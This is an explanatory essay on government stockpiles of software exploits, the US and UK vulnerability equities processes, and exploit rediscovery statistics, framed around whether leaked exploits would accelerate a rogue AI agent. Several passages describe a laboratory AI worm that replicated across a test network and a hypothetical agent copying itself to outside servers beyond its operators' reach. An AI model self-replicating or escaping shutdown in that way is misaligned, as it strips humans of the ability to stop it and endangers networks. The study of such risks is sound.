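# Government stockpiles of software exploits and the danger from rogue AI agents

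## Stockpiled exploits and the claim about rogue AI agents

Intelligence agencies and armed forces keep some software flaws secret so that they can use them to spy on or damage other people's computers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept one such flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for more than five years, along with EternalBlue, its code for exploiting the flaw. Hackers stole the code, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. On 12 May, WannaCry, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, used EternalBlue to spread around the world. A second such program, NotPetya, followed on 27 June. People wrote and released both programs, and neither used AI.

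AI systems can now find software flaws and write attack code, and some researchers fear that one could end up running on machines where no human can stop it. Would a government's secret attack code, if stolen or leaked, make such a system more dangerous? If so, should governments tell software makers about more of the flaws they know? Both questions involve computer security terms that are easy to confuse.

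### Flaws, exploits and access

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. For example, an office printer has a vulnerability if anyone on the network can get its stored documents without the password. A *patch* is an update that fixes the flaw. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the non-profit GovAI, describes two delays before a patch takes effect. The maker needs time to write it, and then the machines' owners need time to install it.

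If the printer's maker does not know of the flaw, no patch exists and the flaw is a *zero-day*. It stops being a zero-day when the maker learns of it, even if millions of machines still have it. The Windows flaw behind EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day when the code came out. The NSA had warned Microsoft after learning of the possible theft, and Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, 59 days before WannaCry. WannaCry spread on machines whose owners had not installed the patch or were running versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported.

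*Disclosure* means telling a product's maker about a vulnerability so that it can write a patch. A researcher who emails the printer company is disclosing, and the NSA did the same, belatedly, when it warned Microsoft. An *exploit* is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, such as a short program that fetches the documents from the printer. A *stockpile* is the set of undisclosed vulnerabilities and exploits that a state keeps for its own use, as the NSA kept EternalBlue. The US government has a formal procedure for deciding which vulnerabilities to keep.

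Exploits vary widely in power. EternalBlue belongs to a small class that Halstead and Righetti call *elite exploits*. An elite exploit lets an attacker run code remotely with at least administrator privileges, works on more than ten million systems, and requires no action from the victim, not even clicking a link. Many exploits that don't meet these criteria are still useful to a spy, who may be targeting a single phone, but they are poorly suited to a program meant to spread by itself.

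Knowing of a flaw, holding an exploit for it and having access to a particular machine are three different things, as events in spring 2017 showed. Microsoft's security bulletin of 14 March disclosed the flaw but did not include working attack code. The Shadow Brokers released that code, known as EternalBlue, a month later. A person with a copy still could not use it on a machine that had the patch or that no outside network could reach. A thief with a stolen password, meanwhile, can get into a computer without having an exploit or knowing of any flaw in it.

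Halstead and Righetti treat finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it as distinct tasks that require different skills. When they surveyed experts and forecasters, between July 2025 and January 2026, the leading AI models were strong at finding vulnerabilities but weak at writing exploits. Exploit writing then improved dramatically with Claude Mythos, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic. A list of vulnerabilities alone would therefore have been much less useful to an AI system in 2025 than working exploits, but that difference has since shrunk.

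States also keep *target lists*, which record the machines or organisations they have attacked, entered or marked for attack. A target list need not contain any exploits to be useful to a thief, because it shows where a way in has existed and may still exist.

### Worms, AI agents and rogue agents

WannaCry and NotPetya were *worms*, malware that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. Worms go back at least as far as 1988, when the Morris worm infected thousands of computers within a day, roughly a tenth of those on the internet at the time.

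An ordinary worm carries fixed code, with exploits that its developers chose in advance. It tries them on each machine it reaches and can't infect a machine where none of them works. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that defenders have so far been able to interrupt a worm's spread by patching the finite set of flaws it exploits.

An *AI agent* is a program that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to choose an action. It carries out the action, reads the result and chooses again. A programmer who asks a coding agent to fix a broken feature does not list the steps. The agent reads the files, tries a change, runs the program and tries something else if the feature is still broken. An agent that broke into computers this way would have no fixed list of exploits for defenders to work through.

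Guan and colleagues built a worm of this kind to test whether it could spread. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They seeded each machine with common real-world vulnerabilities. Without human direction, the worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also used published advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities disclosed after its model's training had ended. Because every machine had a known weakness, the experiment is a poor guide to how far the worm would get among machines with up-to-date patches. Still, the old remedy of patching a handful of flaws would not have stopped it.

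Unlike an ordinary worm, an AI agent needs computers that can run its model. The worm in the experiment used a small model that anyone can download and that fits on a single graphics processor. The strongest models need far more hardware, and Guan and colleagues write that a self-contained worm therefore cannot use them. If so, the agents best able to write their own exploits are also the hardest to keep running on stolen machines, and the small ones that could spread easily would gain the most from exploits that somebody else had written.

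The laboratory worm was still not a *rogue agent*, which is an AI system that pursues goals through its own actions while no human can direct or stop it. The researchers confined the worm to a closed network and built in features to contain it. Any example of a rogue agent has to be hypothetical. Suppose a company assigns an agent to keep a website online, the agent copies itself to outside servers, and the copies keep running after the company has shut down the original and lost track of them.

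A criminal who sends an agent to break into hospitals is misusing AI. However much of the work the agent does unaided, it isn't a rogue agent as long as the criminal can call it off. Misuse can also create a rogue agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, and adds that people could cause this deliberately by releasing highly agentic systems. Such a release starts as misuse, and the system becomes a rogue agent once nobody, including its releaser, can stop it.

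*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. It rates the evidence for loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". It rates the evidence for autonomous replication only "speculative", because the review included just two studies of it and they pointed in opposite directions. These labels grade the strength and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities. No study in the review did well on whether its findings would carry over to real use, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible experiment could do so for the most dangerous properties.

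The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, which is a long time ago in this field. The laboratory worm is stronger evidence that an AI system *can* replicate across a network than the word "speculative" suggests. The experiment cannot show whether a system would start doing so unasked, because the researchers built the worm to spread.

### The accelerant claim

The *accelerant claim* is that state stockpiles would make a rogue agent spread faster or do more harm than it otherwise could. A rogue agent might do terrible damage with a leaked exploit and the claim could still be false, if the agent would have done the same damage without it. What matters is the *counterfactual share*, the part of the agent's harm that would not have happened had the stockpile not existed. Write $H_1$ for the harm the agent does in a world with the stockpile and $H_0$ for the harm it does in a world without.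 The share is then

$$\frac{H_1 - H_0}{H_1}.$$

Suppose an agent would cause \$10 billion of damage if the stockpile exists and \$8 billion if it doesn't. The stockpile's share of the damage would then be one fifth.

For the share to be large, five things have to be true:

1. States keep enough exploits for long enough to matter.
2. Exploits and target lists get out.
3. Such exploits are what limits self-propagating attacks.
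4. A rogue agent would obtain and use them.
5. It could not soon find equally good ones itself.

Premise 1 is about how many exploits a state holds and how long the flaws behind them go unreported. If a state held only a few exploits, or if other people found and reported the same flaws within months, a thief would gain little. Premise 2 is that exploits and lists get out. There is one undoubted case of this, from 2017, but one case is not enough to establish how often it happens or whether what gets out is still fresh.

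Halstead and Righetti support premise 3, that exploits are the limiting factor. They conclude that elite exploits are the main bottleneck for worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. The experts and forecasters in their survey broadly agreed that developing such an exploit is much harder than the other tasks involved, in many cases by a factor of ten or more. The survey was small, with 17 to 21 respondents in each wave. A bigger limitation here is that the study covers only worms whose code stays fixed and excludes those that can change their own code. The laboratory worm spread through common vulnerabilities and needed no stockpile. So the bottleneck looks well supported for worms that people write, but much less so for an agent, which might make up for weaker exploits by trying more things.

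Obtaining the exploits (premise 4) could be trivial or close to impossible, depending on how they got out. Anyone could download EternalBlue after April 2017. An exploit that one intelligence service steals from another and keeps secret is nearly as hard for an agent to get as it was before the theft. To use an exploit, the agent would then have to find machines that still have the flaw.

Premise 5 depends on the word "soon". A stolen exploit is of little use to an agent that could write its own elite exploit in a week, but it would help a lot if the agent needed a year and the flaw stayed unpatched in the meantime. This premise is in some tension with the one about obtaining exploits, since an agent skilled enough to break into an intelligence service and steal its exploits could probably write some of its own. The accelerant claim is therefore most convincing for a moderately skilled agent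 that finds exploits someone else has already made public.

The claim needs all five premises, so modest doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole claim a probability of $0.8^5$, or about one in three. That figure is not very reliable, because a premise can be partly true, which would reduce the counterfactual share without bringing it to zero.

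### Disclosure is a separate question

Governments might be right to disclose more flaws even if the accelerant claim is false, for example because no rogue agent ever appears. Criminals and rival states can also use leaked exploits, as they did in 2017. Even without a leak, someone else may find the same flaw, and everyone who uses the product, including the government's own offices, is exposed until a patch arrives.

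Even if the claim were true, it would not follow directly that agencies should disclose the flaws they hold. An agency that discloses a flaw loses a source of intelligence or a means of attack, whatever happens with AI. Securing the stockpile better might remove much of the risk while giving up less. Disclosure would also do little about a stolen target list, which can remain useful after any single flaw on the listed machines is fixed.

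Disclosure protects only the machines whose owners install the patch, and AI agents complicate the case for disclosure. Attackers as well as defenders can learn about a flaw from a published patch or advisory. The laboratory worm turned three such advisories into working attacks, and Guan and colleagues warn that a worm able to do this within days of publication could outpace many organisations' patching. A government worried about rogue agents would therefore have to consider how quickly owners install patches as well as how many flaws it discloses.

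## How governments decide whether to keep a vulnerability

When a US agency finds a flaw that the product's maker doesn't know about, several parts of the government have a stake in whether it is kept secret. Officials call these stakes *equities*. If the flaw is in a popular phone, an intelligence service could use it to read a foreign general's messages, and the FBI could use it to unlock a suspect's phone. The people who defend government networks would want a patch, because their colleagues carry the same phone. The Commerce Department may worry that an American manufacturer will lose sales if foreign customers learn that the government kept the flaw secret, and the State Department may worry about allied ministers who use the phone.

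The US procedure for settling these conflicts is the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (VEP), which is executive policy, not law. The agencies it bound mostly ignored it for its first few years.

### From a secret policy to a public charter

The VEP grew out of a 2008 presidential directive on cybersecurity. Officials worked out the details over the next two years, and the policy took effect on 16 February 2010. The public could not read it until the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued for the text. The group obtained a heavily redacted copy of the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), which still shows the outline of the process. Agencies submit newly discovered flaws, a secretariat at the NSA circulates them, experts from each agency make a recommendation, and an Equities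 Review Board decides, by majority vote if its members cannot agree. Agencies did not have to submit flaws they had found before the start date, although they were expected to volunteer any that seemed especially dangerous.

Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, said in Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that in practice the NSA reviewed its own finds internally between 2010 and 2013. The cases did not reach the National Security Council, he said, and the other agencies were not properly involved. The NSA held the EternalBlue flaw for more than five years, so it must have found the flaw either before the policy applied or while the interagency review barely existed. Whether the board ever considered the flaw later is not public.

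The government acknowledged the process only in April 2014, after researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that websites use to encrypt traffic. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known of Heartbleed for at least two years and had exploited it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, denied this. In the same statement, it said that a formal process existed and was "biased toward responsibly disclosing" flaws.

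In a White House statement later that month, Daniel wrote that a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws would not serve national security if it left the internet and the American people exposed. He also listed some of the factors officials weigh, including how much harm an adversary could do with the flaw and whether the intelligence could come from somewhere else. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile*, a law review article by Amy Gaudion (2024), quotes his assurance that the government had "re-invigorated" its efforts to follow existing policy, a word that fits what he later said about 2010 to 2013.

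The White House published a full charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, on 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry. It is still the most detailed public account of how the decisions work.

### The charter step by step

An agency must submit a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw is newly discovered if the government found it after 16 February 2010. It is publicly known if its maker knows about it or if information about it is in the public domain.

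The submitting agency sends a description of the flaw to the secretariat, which is still at the NSA, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other participants. Any agency with a stake in the decision then has five business days to say whether it agrees. If it disagrees, it has seven business days to seek a compromise with the submitting agency and the secretariat. Unresolved disputes go to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent.

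Ten departments and agencies have permanent seats:

- the Office of Management and Budget
- the ODNI
- the Departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce
- the Central Intelligence Agency

The FBI takes part through the Department of Justice, and the NSA and US Cyber Command through the Department of Defense. Other agencies can join a case in which they have a stake, but Gaudion points out that it is far from clear how they would learn that the case exists.

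If the board can't reach consensus, it votes, and an agency with a stake in the decision can contest the result before it becomes final. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw tells the maker, preferably within seven business days, and checks whether the maker is acting on it. News of a disputed flaw could therefore take about eight weeks to reach the maker even if everyone meets the deadlines. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reviews it every year until it decides to disclose it, someone fixes it or it becomes public.

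The board can also choose options between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. It can restrict how agencies use the flaw, warn US and allied government bodies in secret, pass on protective advice without revealing the flaw, or let the maker find out by "indirect means", a phrase the charter does not explain.

The default is disclosure. An agency that wants to keep a flaw secret must show a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The charter has no test for when an interest is overriding, so a majority of the board decides in disputed cases.

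### An invented flaw and the criteria

The charter's criteria fall into four groups: defence, operations (intelligence, law enforcement and military use), relations with industry, and relations with other countries. A hypothetical case shows how they conflict.

Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a gateway, a device that lets staff connect to an office network from home. The flaw lets an outsider in without a password. Of the 200,000 of these gateways in use, a quarter are in the United States, where the owners include hospitals and several federal agencies. A hostile state's missile programme also uses the gateway.

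On defence, the reviewers consider how widely people use the product, what an attacker would gain, how likely others are to learn of the flaw, and whether a patch would solve the problem. Nearly all of these considerations favour disclosing the gateway's flaw. But a patch also helps attackers by revealing the flaw, so reviewers have to judge whether enough owners would install it to outweigh this. If the gateway's maker had gone out of business, disclosure might reveal the flaw to attackers without fixing anything. Suppose instead that the maker is diligent, and that four fifths of owners would install the patch within two months and the rest never would.

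The reviewers consider how valuable the flaw is for operations, how well it works and whether there is another way to get the same results. Suppose the NSA is using it to read the missile programme's mail, has no other way in, and expects to have one in six months. The reviewers also consider how companies and foreign governments would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw. In this example, two allied defence ministries own the gateway.

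The charter does not assign weights to these considerations. Homeland Security would presumably argue for disclosure and the NSA for keeping the flaw, and the board might decide to keep it for six months while quietly warning federal agencies and the two allies. The hospitals would remain exposed in the meantime. The Department of Health and Human Services would be the natural agency to represent them, but it has no permanent seat on the board.

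The NSA would have little reason to keep the flaw if it already had another source inside the missile programme, and little reason to disclose it if hardly anyone outside that programme used the gateway. In the version above, the decision depends almost entirely on the chance that somebody else finds the flaw within six months, and the reviewers can only guess at that. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who used to work at Microsoft, told Zetter Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for such risk assessments. She said even Microsoft struggles to tell how many other products contain a given piece of its code.

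The published criteria date from 2017 and, unsurprisingly, do not mention AI or autonomous agents. They refer to "threat actors", which a reviewer could take to include a rogue agent. Theft also gets little attention. Reviewers consider whether threat actors might discover or acquire knowledge of the flaw, which can cover a leak, but no separate criterion deals with how well the agency guards the exploit it has built. For the accelerant claim, this gap is more serious than the omission of AI, because the claim is about exploits that are leaked or stolen.

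### Flaws that never reach the board

Flaws are exempt from review if they are subject to restrictions, such as those in a non-disclosure agreement with a seller or a memorandum of understanding with a foreign government. Sensitive operations are also exempt, but the charter does not define the term. Gaudion cites critics who fear that agencies could avoid review by calling almost any intelligence or police operation sensitive.

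It is unclear how many of the flaws the government buys are exempt. Gaudion takes the words "newly discovered" to exclude all purchased flaws, because the government did not discover them. Zetter Zero Day describes a narrower exemption, for purchases under a non-disclosure agreement. The older U.S. policy, from 2010, favours the narrower reading because it starts the process for a vulnerability "from whatever source". In practice the difference may be small, because a seller who hopes to sell the same flaw to other customers has a strong reason to insist on an agreement. Those are also the flaws that other buyers are most likely to have, so the exemption removes from review some of the cases where secrecy protects the public least.

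Agencies must report exempt flaws to the head of the process and tell the other members how many they have excluded, but nobody outside the government checks that they do. Gaudion finds no mechanism for checking whether agencies follow the charter and no penalty if they don't, and adds that agencies differ in how they decide what to submit.

A more benign exemption covers flaws already headed for disclosure. When outside researchers report a flaw to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that coordinates repairs with manufacturers, the report does not go to the board.

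### The published figures

The best-known figure comes from the NSA, which stated in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The rest included flaws that makers had fixed before the NSA told them and flaws it kept secret for national security reasons.

The NSA's figure is hard to interpret. The agency did not give the total, so the 9% could be five flaws or five hundred. It also did not say how long it had used flaws before disclosing them. The percentage counts every flaw equally, though some would do far more harm than others if leaked. An agency could disclose 99 minor flaws, keep one as powerful as EternalBlue, and report a disclosure rate of 99%.

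A 2019 law requires the Director of National Intelligence to report vulnerability counts to the congressional intelligence committees every year. The number of flaws that agencies submitted for review and the number they excluded, by category, remain classified. An unclassified appendix must give the number disclosed and the number of those known to have been patched. Since a 2022 amendment, the Director must publish this appendix.

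Only one such appendix is known to be public, the ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, put the page online as the Biden administration was ending. According to the appendix, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. The number patched is "unknown", because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

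Outsiders cannot check the 91% figure against the 39 flaws disclosed in 2023, because the number kept is still secret. If the board disclosed 91% of the flaws it reviewed that year, it reviewed about 43 and kept four, but if it disclosed only half, it kept 39.

The ten reconsiderations are more informative, because they show that the government began the year with at least ten flaws it had earlier chosen to keep, and that the yearly review sometimes leads to disclosure. The appendix does not give the reason for the reversals. They would be valuable evidence on how often secret flaws stay secret if the board changed its mind because criminals or foreign services had begun to exploit the same flaws, but they would show little if the NSA had simply finished with them. A Wyden aide told Zetter Zero Day that the public also does not know how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones.

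The lack of a patch count is odd. The charter directs the disclosing agency to follow up with the maker, so someone should have at least part of the information on file.

### The British process

GCHQ (2018), the British signals intelligence agency, and its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published an account of Britain's process a year after the American charter. As in the American process, the default is to disclose a flaw. According to the IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, disclosure is presumed to be in the national interest, and keeping a flaw requires a clear and overriding national security benefit.

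Three bodies handle the decisions. A technical panel of experts from the intelligence agencies considers the flaw first. An Equity Board, chaired by a senior civil servant, and an oversight committee sit above the panel. IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* adds that NCSC staff take part at every stage and that the reviewers revisit each decision within twelve months. The criteria are much the same as the American ones: what remedies exist, how much the agencies need the flaw, and how dangerous it is to leave it open.

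The American and British systems differ in who makes the decisions and who oversees them. The American board includes departments such as Commerce and Energy, whose main work is not espionage. The British decision-makers come almost entirely from the intelligence community, a complaint made in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a statement by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies. But Britain has outside oversight from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who also supervises the intelligence agencies' use of their surveillance powers. The commissioner first took on the task at the request of GCHQ's director, and the oversight has had a legal basis since 8 December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. The American process has no equivalent overseer, only reports to Congress. Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE,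 has published a framework that combines features of both systems. It has a review board inside the agency, a final decision by the agency's chief when officials cannot agree, and independent review bodies outside the agency.

The NCSC calls the idea of disclosing every flaw "naïve" in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. It argues that if it were separate from GCHQ, the spies would still look for flaws, but defenders would see fewer of them and have less influence over what happened next. This is a decent argument for involving defenders in the decisions, but it does little to show that any particular flaw is worth keeping.

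### Nobody but us

Keeping a flaw is much easier to defend if no one else could use it. The NSA calls this judgement *NOBUS*, short for "nobody but us". In 2013, Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, gave the example of an encryption weakness that takes acres of supercomputers to exploit. He argued that if only the NSA has the supercomputers, it has no legal or ethical duty to get the weakness fixed and may use it to protect Americans.

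Other things besides computing power can give one side such an advantage. Much of the world's internet traffic passes through the United States and its closest intelligence partners, so they can exploit weaknesses that require access to the cables. American law gives the US government leverage over American technology companies. Money and skill also help, though these advantages are less secure. A flaw in Apple's phone software could fetch \$250,000 on the grey market in 2012, which most hobbyists could not afford but any government easily could. An internal NSA memo from the same year noted that other states were improving their skills.

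Someone who steals the method for Hayden's encryption attack still lacks the supercomputers to run it, but someone who steals an exploit like EternalBlue has everything needed to use it, because the NSA's only advantage was that nobody else knew about the flaw or had the code. Some of the tools that the Shadow Brokers published were reportedly "point and shoot". The NSA may have been right for five years that no one else would find the Windows flaw, but the leak still gave others the exploit. Hayden himself said after WannaCry that he could not defend an agency that holds powerful tools if it cannot keep them in its own hands.

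A flaw that the government bought is also a poor candidate for NOBUS, because the seller knows of it and may sell it again. Judgements about what rivals can do become outdated, and the agency may not notice, because a rival that has found the same flaw will try to use it quietly. The charter does not use the term NOBUS. Its closest criterion is how likely others are to learn of the flaw, which is better because it calls for an estimate rather than a yes or no. AI models that can find flaws and write exploits weaken any NOBUS judgement based only on rivals' lack of skill, but have little effect on those based on access to cables or legal powers.

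### The process in 2026

The 2017 charter still appears to be in force. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey, a former White House official, and Michael Daniel (2026) treated the VEP as the current process in September 2026, but argued that it must change because so many vulnerabilities are being found with AI. It is less clear who runs the process. The charter assigns the job to the White House cybersecurity coordinator or an equivalent successor, and the first Trump administration abolished the coordinator post in 2018. Gaudion, writing in 2024, could only infer which official was the successor.

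The government has meanwhile built a second channel for flaws. An executive order of June 2026 called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing vulnerabilities with the help of AI, and the White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) manage it, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. All three also take part in the VEP, CISA through Homeland Security. Flaws that companies report to Gold Eagle may well bypass the board, as researchers' reports to CISA already do.

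An administration can change the VEP without Congress. Healey told Zetter Zero Day in early 2025 that he could easily imagine the default under President Trump shifting from disclosing flaws to keeping them. The public might not find out about such a change. The U.S. Code requires an intelligence agency to tell the intelligence committees within 30 days about any significant change in how it decides which flaws to submit, but the reporting section doesn't require similar notice when the board changes how it votes on them.

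## How many exploits states hold and how long they stay secret

The accelerant claim assumes that states keep enough exploits, for long enough, to matter. No government publishes its total. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016) gives the best-known outside estimate, which puts the American arsenal in the dozens. Healey found it hard to reach a figure much above 50 or 60, though many experts had guessed hundreds or thousands.

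### Counting a secret arsenal

Healey and a class of graduate students at Columbia University first estimated how many flaws the government added to its stockpile each year. They estimated dozens a year for the period before 2014, when the NSA largely made its own decisions, and single digits a year after that. The main evidence for the lower figure is a White House leak, according to which officials reviewed about 100 flaws in one year, probably 2015, and kept about two for offensive use. A former White House official who had worked on the reviews later cited the same numbers in his articles.

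To estimate the total stockpile from yearly additions, Healey assumed that the United States had been collecting for at least 15 years, that agencies use up about half their flaws each year, and that software makers or other attackers make another quarter useless. He also assumed, without giving a source, that an unused flaw has a half-life of about 12 months. The total depends heavily on the half-life. If an agency adds 24 flaws a year for 15 years and never uses any, it ends up with 48 if the half-life is one year and about 160 if it is five years.

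Healey looked for ways to check the estimate of "dozens". A catalogue of NSA hacking tools that leaked in 2013 listed 50 capabilities, which is the same order of magnitude. Security companies spotted only 40 to 54 zero-days in real attacks worldwide in 2015, and he reasoned that they would have seen far more if several large states each held hundreds. But a careful spy's exploits are the least likely to be spotted, which weakens this argument. Leaked documents also showed that the NSA had \$25.1 million for buying flaws. Healey calculated that such a budget would have bought 50 to 250 a year before 2014, and the top of that range is well above "dozens".

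Healey's total also excludes flaws in products that Americans and their allies rarely use, flaws in military systems, and exploits for flaws that are already public, all of which a rogue agent could use. It covers only one country. Healey cites an estimate that about 30 states were acquiring offensive capabilities, but no count comparable to his exists for China or Russia.

Contractors may hold a large share of the exploits available to a state. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), reports that people in the trade believe roughly two dozen companies sell exploits to the United States and its allies. Some buyers limit how many flaws they hold for any one system, and may pay a developer to keep further exploits "on the shelf" until they want them. In March 2016, one research group that Ablon and Bogart studied had 66 exploits that were not public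 and still worked on maintained products, more than the 50 or 60 that Healey estimates for the entire US government. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the group's exploits covered products from 64 vendors, some of them presumably obscure, and its customers are not public. But it suggests that Healey's estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

### The RAND study

Ablon and Bogart call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Its collection is about the closest thing to a state stockpile that outside researchers have studied. Some members had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. Its records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, not counting 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

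By March 2016, outsiders had found and published the flaws behind 75 of the exploits, and BUSBY had given away another eight. Programmers had removed the flaws behind 21 more while rewriting code for other reasons, apparently without noticing them. The status of 24 was uncertain. The remaining 79 were still secret, including 13 that Ablon and Bogart call "immortal" because the makers of the affected products no longer issued updates.

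Ablon and Bogart estimated how long exploits stay secret using survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive the trial. The method counts the years that each still-secret exploit has lasted so far. Averaging only the exploits that are no longer secret would give too low a figure, because the longest-lasting ones are still secret. They applied the method to the 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and were either still secret or had been exposed by outsiders.

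The median exploit survived for 5.07 years (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 7.6). A quarter survived less than about a year and a half, and a quarter more than nine and a half years. The average was 6.9 years (interval 5.4 to 8.8), but it is less reliable than the median. Only seven exploits were still under observation after eight years, so the average depends on a curve that Ablon and Bogart fitted to the data and extended beyond the observed period.

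Nothing about a flaw reliably predicted how long it would last, including its type, the platform and whether the source code was public. But so few exploits in each category had died that the study could easily have missed a real difference. Two of the weaker patterns bear on the accelerant claim. *Remote* exploits, which work across a network and are the kind a worm needs, had an estimated life of 5.1 years, compared with 7.6 years for *local* ones, which only help an attacker who is already on the machine. The seven bought exploits that died had lasted less than a year and a half on average. If that holds more widely, the purchased flaws that American agencies can exempt from review are also the ones outsiders find soonest.

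The study's other famous number, 5.7%, is an estimate of how much of a stockpile outsiders make public within a year. Ablon and Bogart imagined an organisation that checks its stock once a year, discards the flaws others have published and keeps adding new ones. In the median year, outsiders had published 5.76% of the stock. In a conference talk on the study, Ablon stressed that the figure depends heavily on the time between checks. It was 0.87% for checks every 90 days and 40% for all 14 years taken together.

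The 5.7% figure does not match the lifespans. At a steady loss of 5.7% a year, the average flaw would last about 17 years, not 6.9, and three quarters of flaws would survive for five years. In the survival data, only half survived that long, and about a fifth did not last a year. An average of 6.9 years corresponds to a constant loss of about 13.5% a year.

The gap probably has two causes. The yearly rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, larger than the median itself, and a median doesn't show how high the rate was in the worst years. The yearly calculation also counted some flaws that rewrites had removed and some of uncertain status, which the survival analysis left out. For estimating how long a particular flaw will stay secret, about 13.5% is a better figure than the 5.7% in the report's summary.

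### Rediscovery in public bug records

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often people independently find the same flaw, using flaws reported to software makers, whose records often show duplicate reports. The study defined the *rediscovery rate* as the share of flaws with at least one independent duplicate report. Across more than 2,600 flaws, almost all of high or critical severity, the overall rate was 12.7%.

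The share of flaws that had a second finder was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser (195 of 1,798), 14% for the Firefox browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system (77 of 352). For OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained Heartbleed, it was 3.5% (two of 57).

These figures come from the revised edition of October 2017. The original July edition gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox because it counted duplicates that Google's testing software generated automatically and others that one person had filed twice. In the July edition, Herr and colleagues also suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. The revision dropped that thought experiment, so the estimate is not reliable.

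The method misses some rediscoveries. A second report can only arrive between the first report and the public announcement, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already public. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the duplicates arrived within a month of the first report. If the makers had waited a year to announce the flaws, more people would presumably have found them. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because people who hunt for bugs in popular products often use the same tools on the same code, which makes them more likely to find the same flaws.

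The RAND sample is much more like a state's holdings than the Herr study's is. It consists of working exploits that skilled people built for governments and tried to keep secret, whereas the people who found the flaws in the Herr study wanted them fixed. Ablon and Bogart suspect that exploit developers look for different flaws than public bug hunters do, and that they rely more on reading code by hand and less on automated testing. Still, the RAND sample comes from a single group, and Ablon warned in her talk that the results generalise only to similar collections.

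Once the 5.7% is set aside, the two studies hardly disagree: 13.5% a year in one and 12.7% in the other. I would not make much of the match, if only because one rate covers a year and the other covers however long the maker took to announce the flaw. <br>

Neither study measures how often a rival spy service finds a flaw and says nothing. That rate matters most for a NOBUS judgement, and both studies can only put a lower limit on it. It matters less for the accelerant claim, because a leaked exploit keeps its full value until somebody tells the software's maker about the flaw, and the RAND lifespans come close to measuring how long that takes.

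### What the rates imply

If others rediscover a share $c$ of secret flaws each year, the chance that a given flaw stays secret for $n$ years is

$$(1-c)^n.$$

For a stock of $N$ flaws, the chance that others find at least one within a year is $1-(1-c)^N$. The table shows the results of both formulas with $c$ set to the published 5.7%, the 13.5% implied by the RAND lifespans, a round 15%, and the 50% implied by Healey's assumed half-life.

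| Yearly rediscovery rate | Chance a flaw stays secret for five years | Expected number found per year, out of 50 | Chance that others find at least one of 50 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 75% | about 3 | 95% |
| 13.5% | 48% | about 7 | over 99% |
| 15% | 44% | 7 or 8 | over 99% |
| 50% | 3% | 25 | over 99% |

These rates support arguments both for and against stockpiling. If the chance that someone else finds a given flaw is below about 13% a year, the flaw is more likely than not to stay secret for five years, so an agency can reasonably expect years of use from it. But an agency with 50 flaws can be almost certain that someone else will find at least one of them within a year, and it does not know which one.

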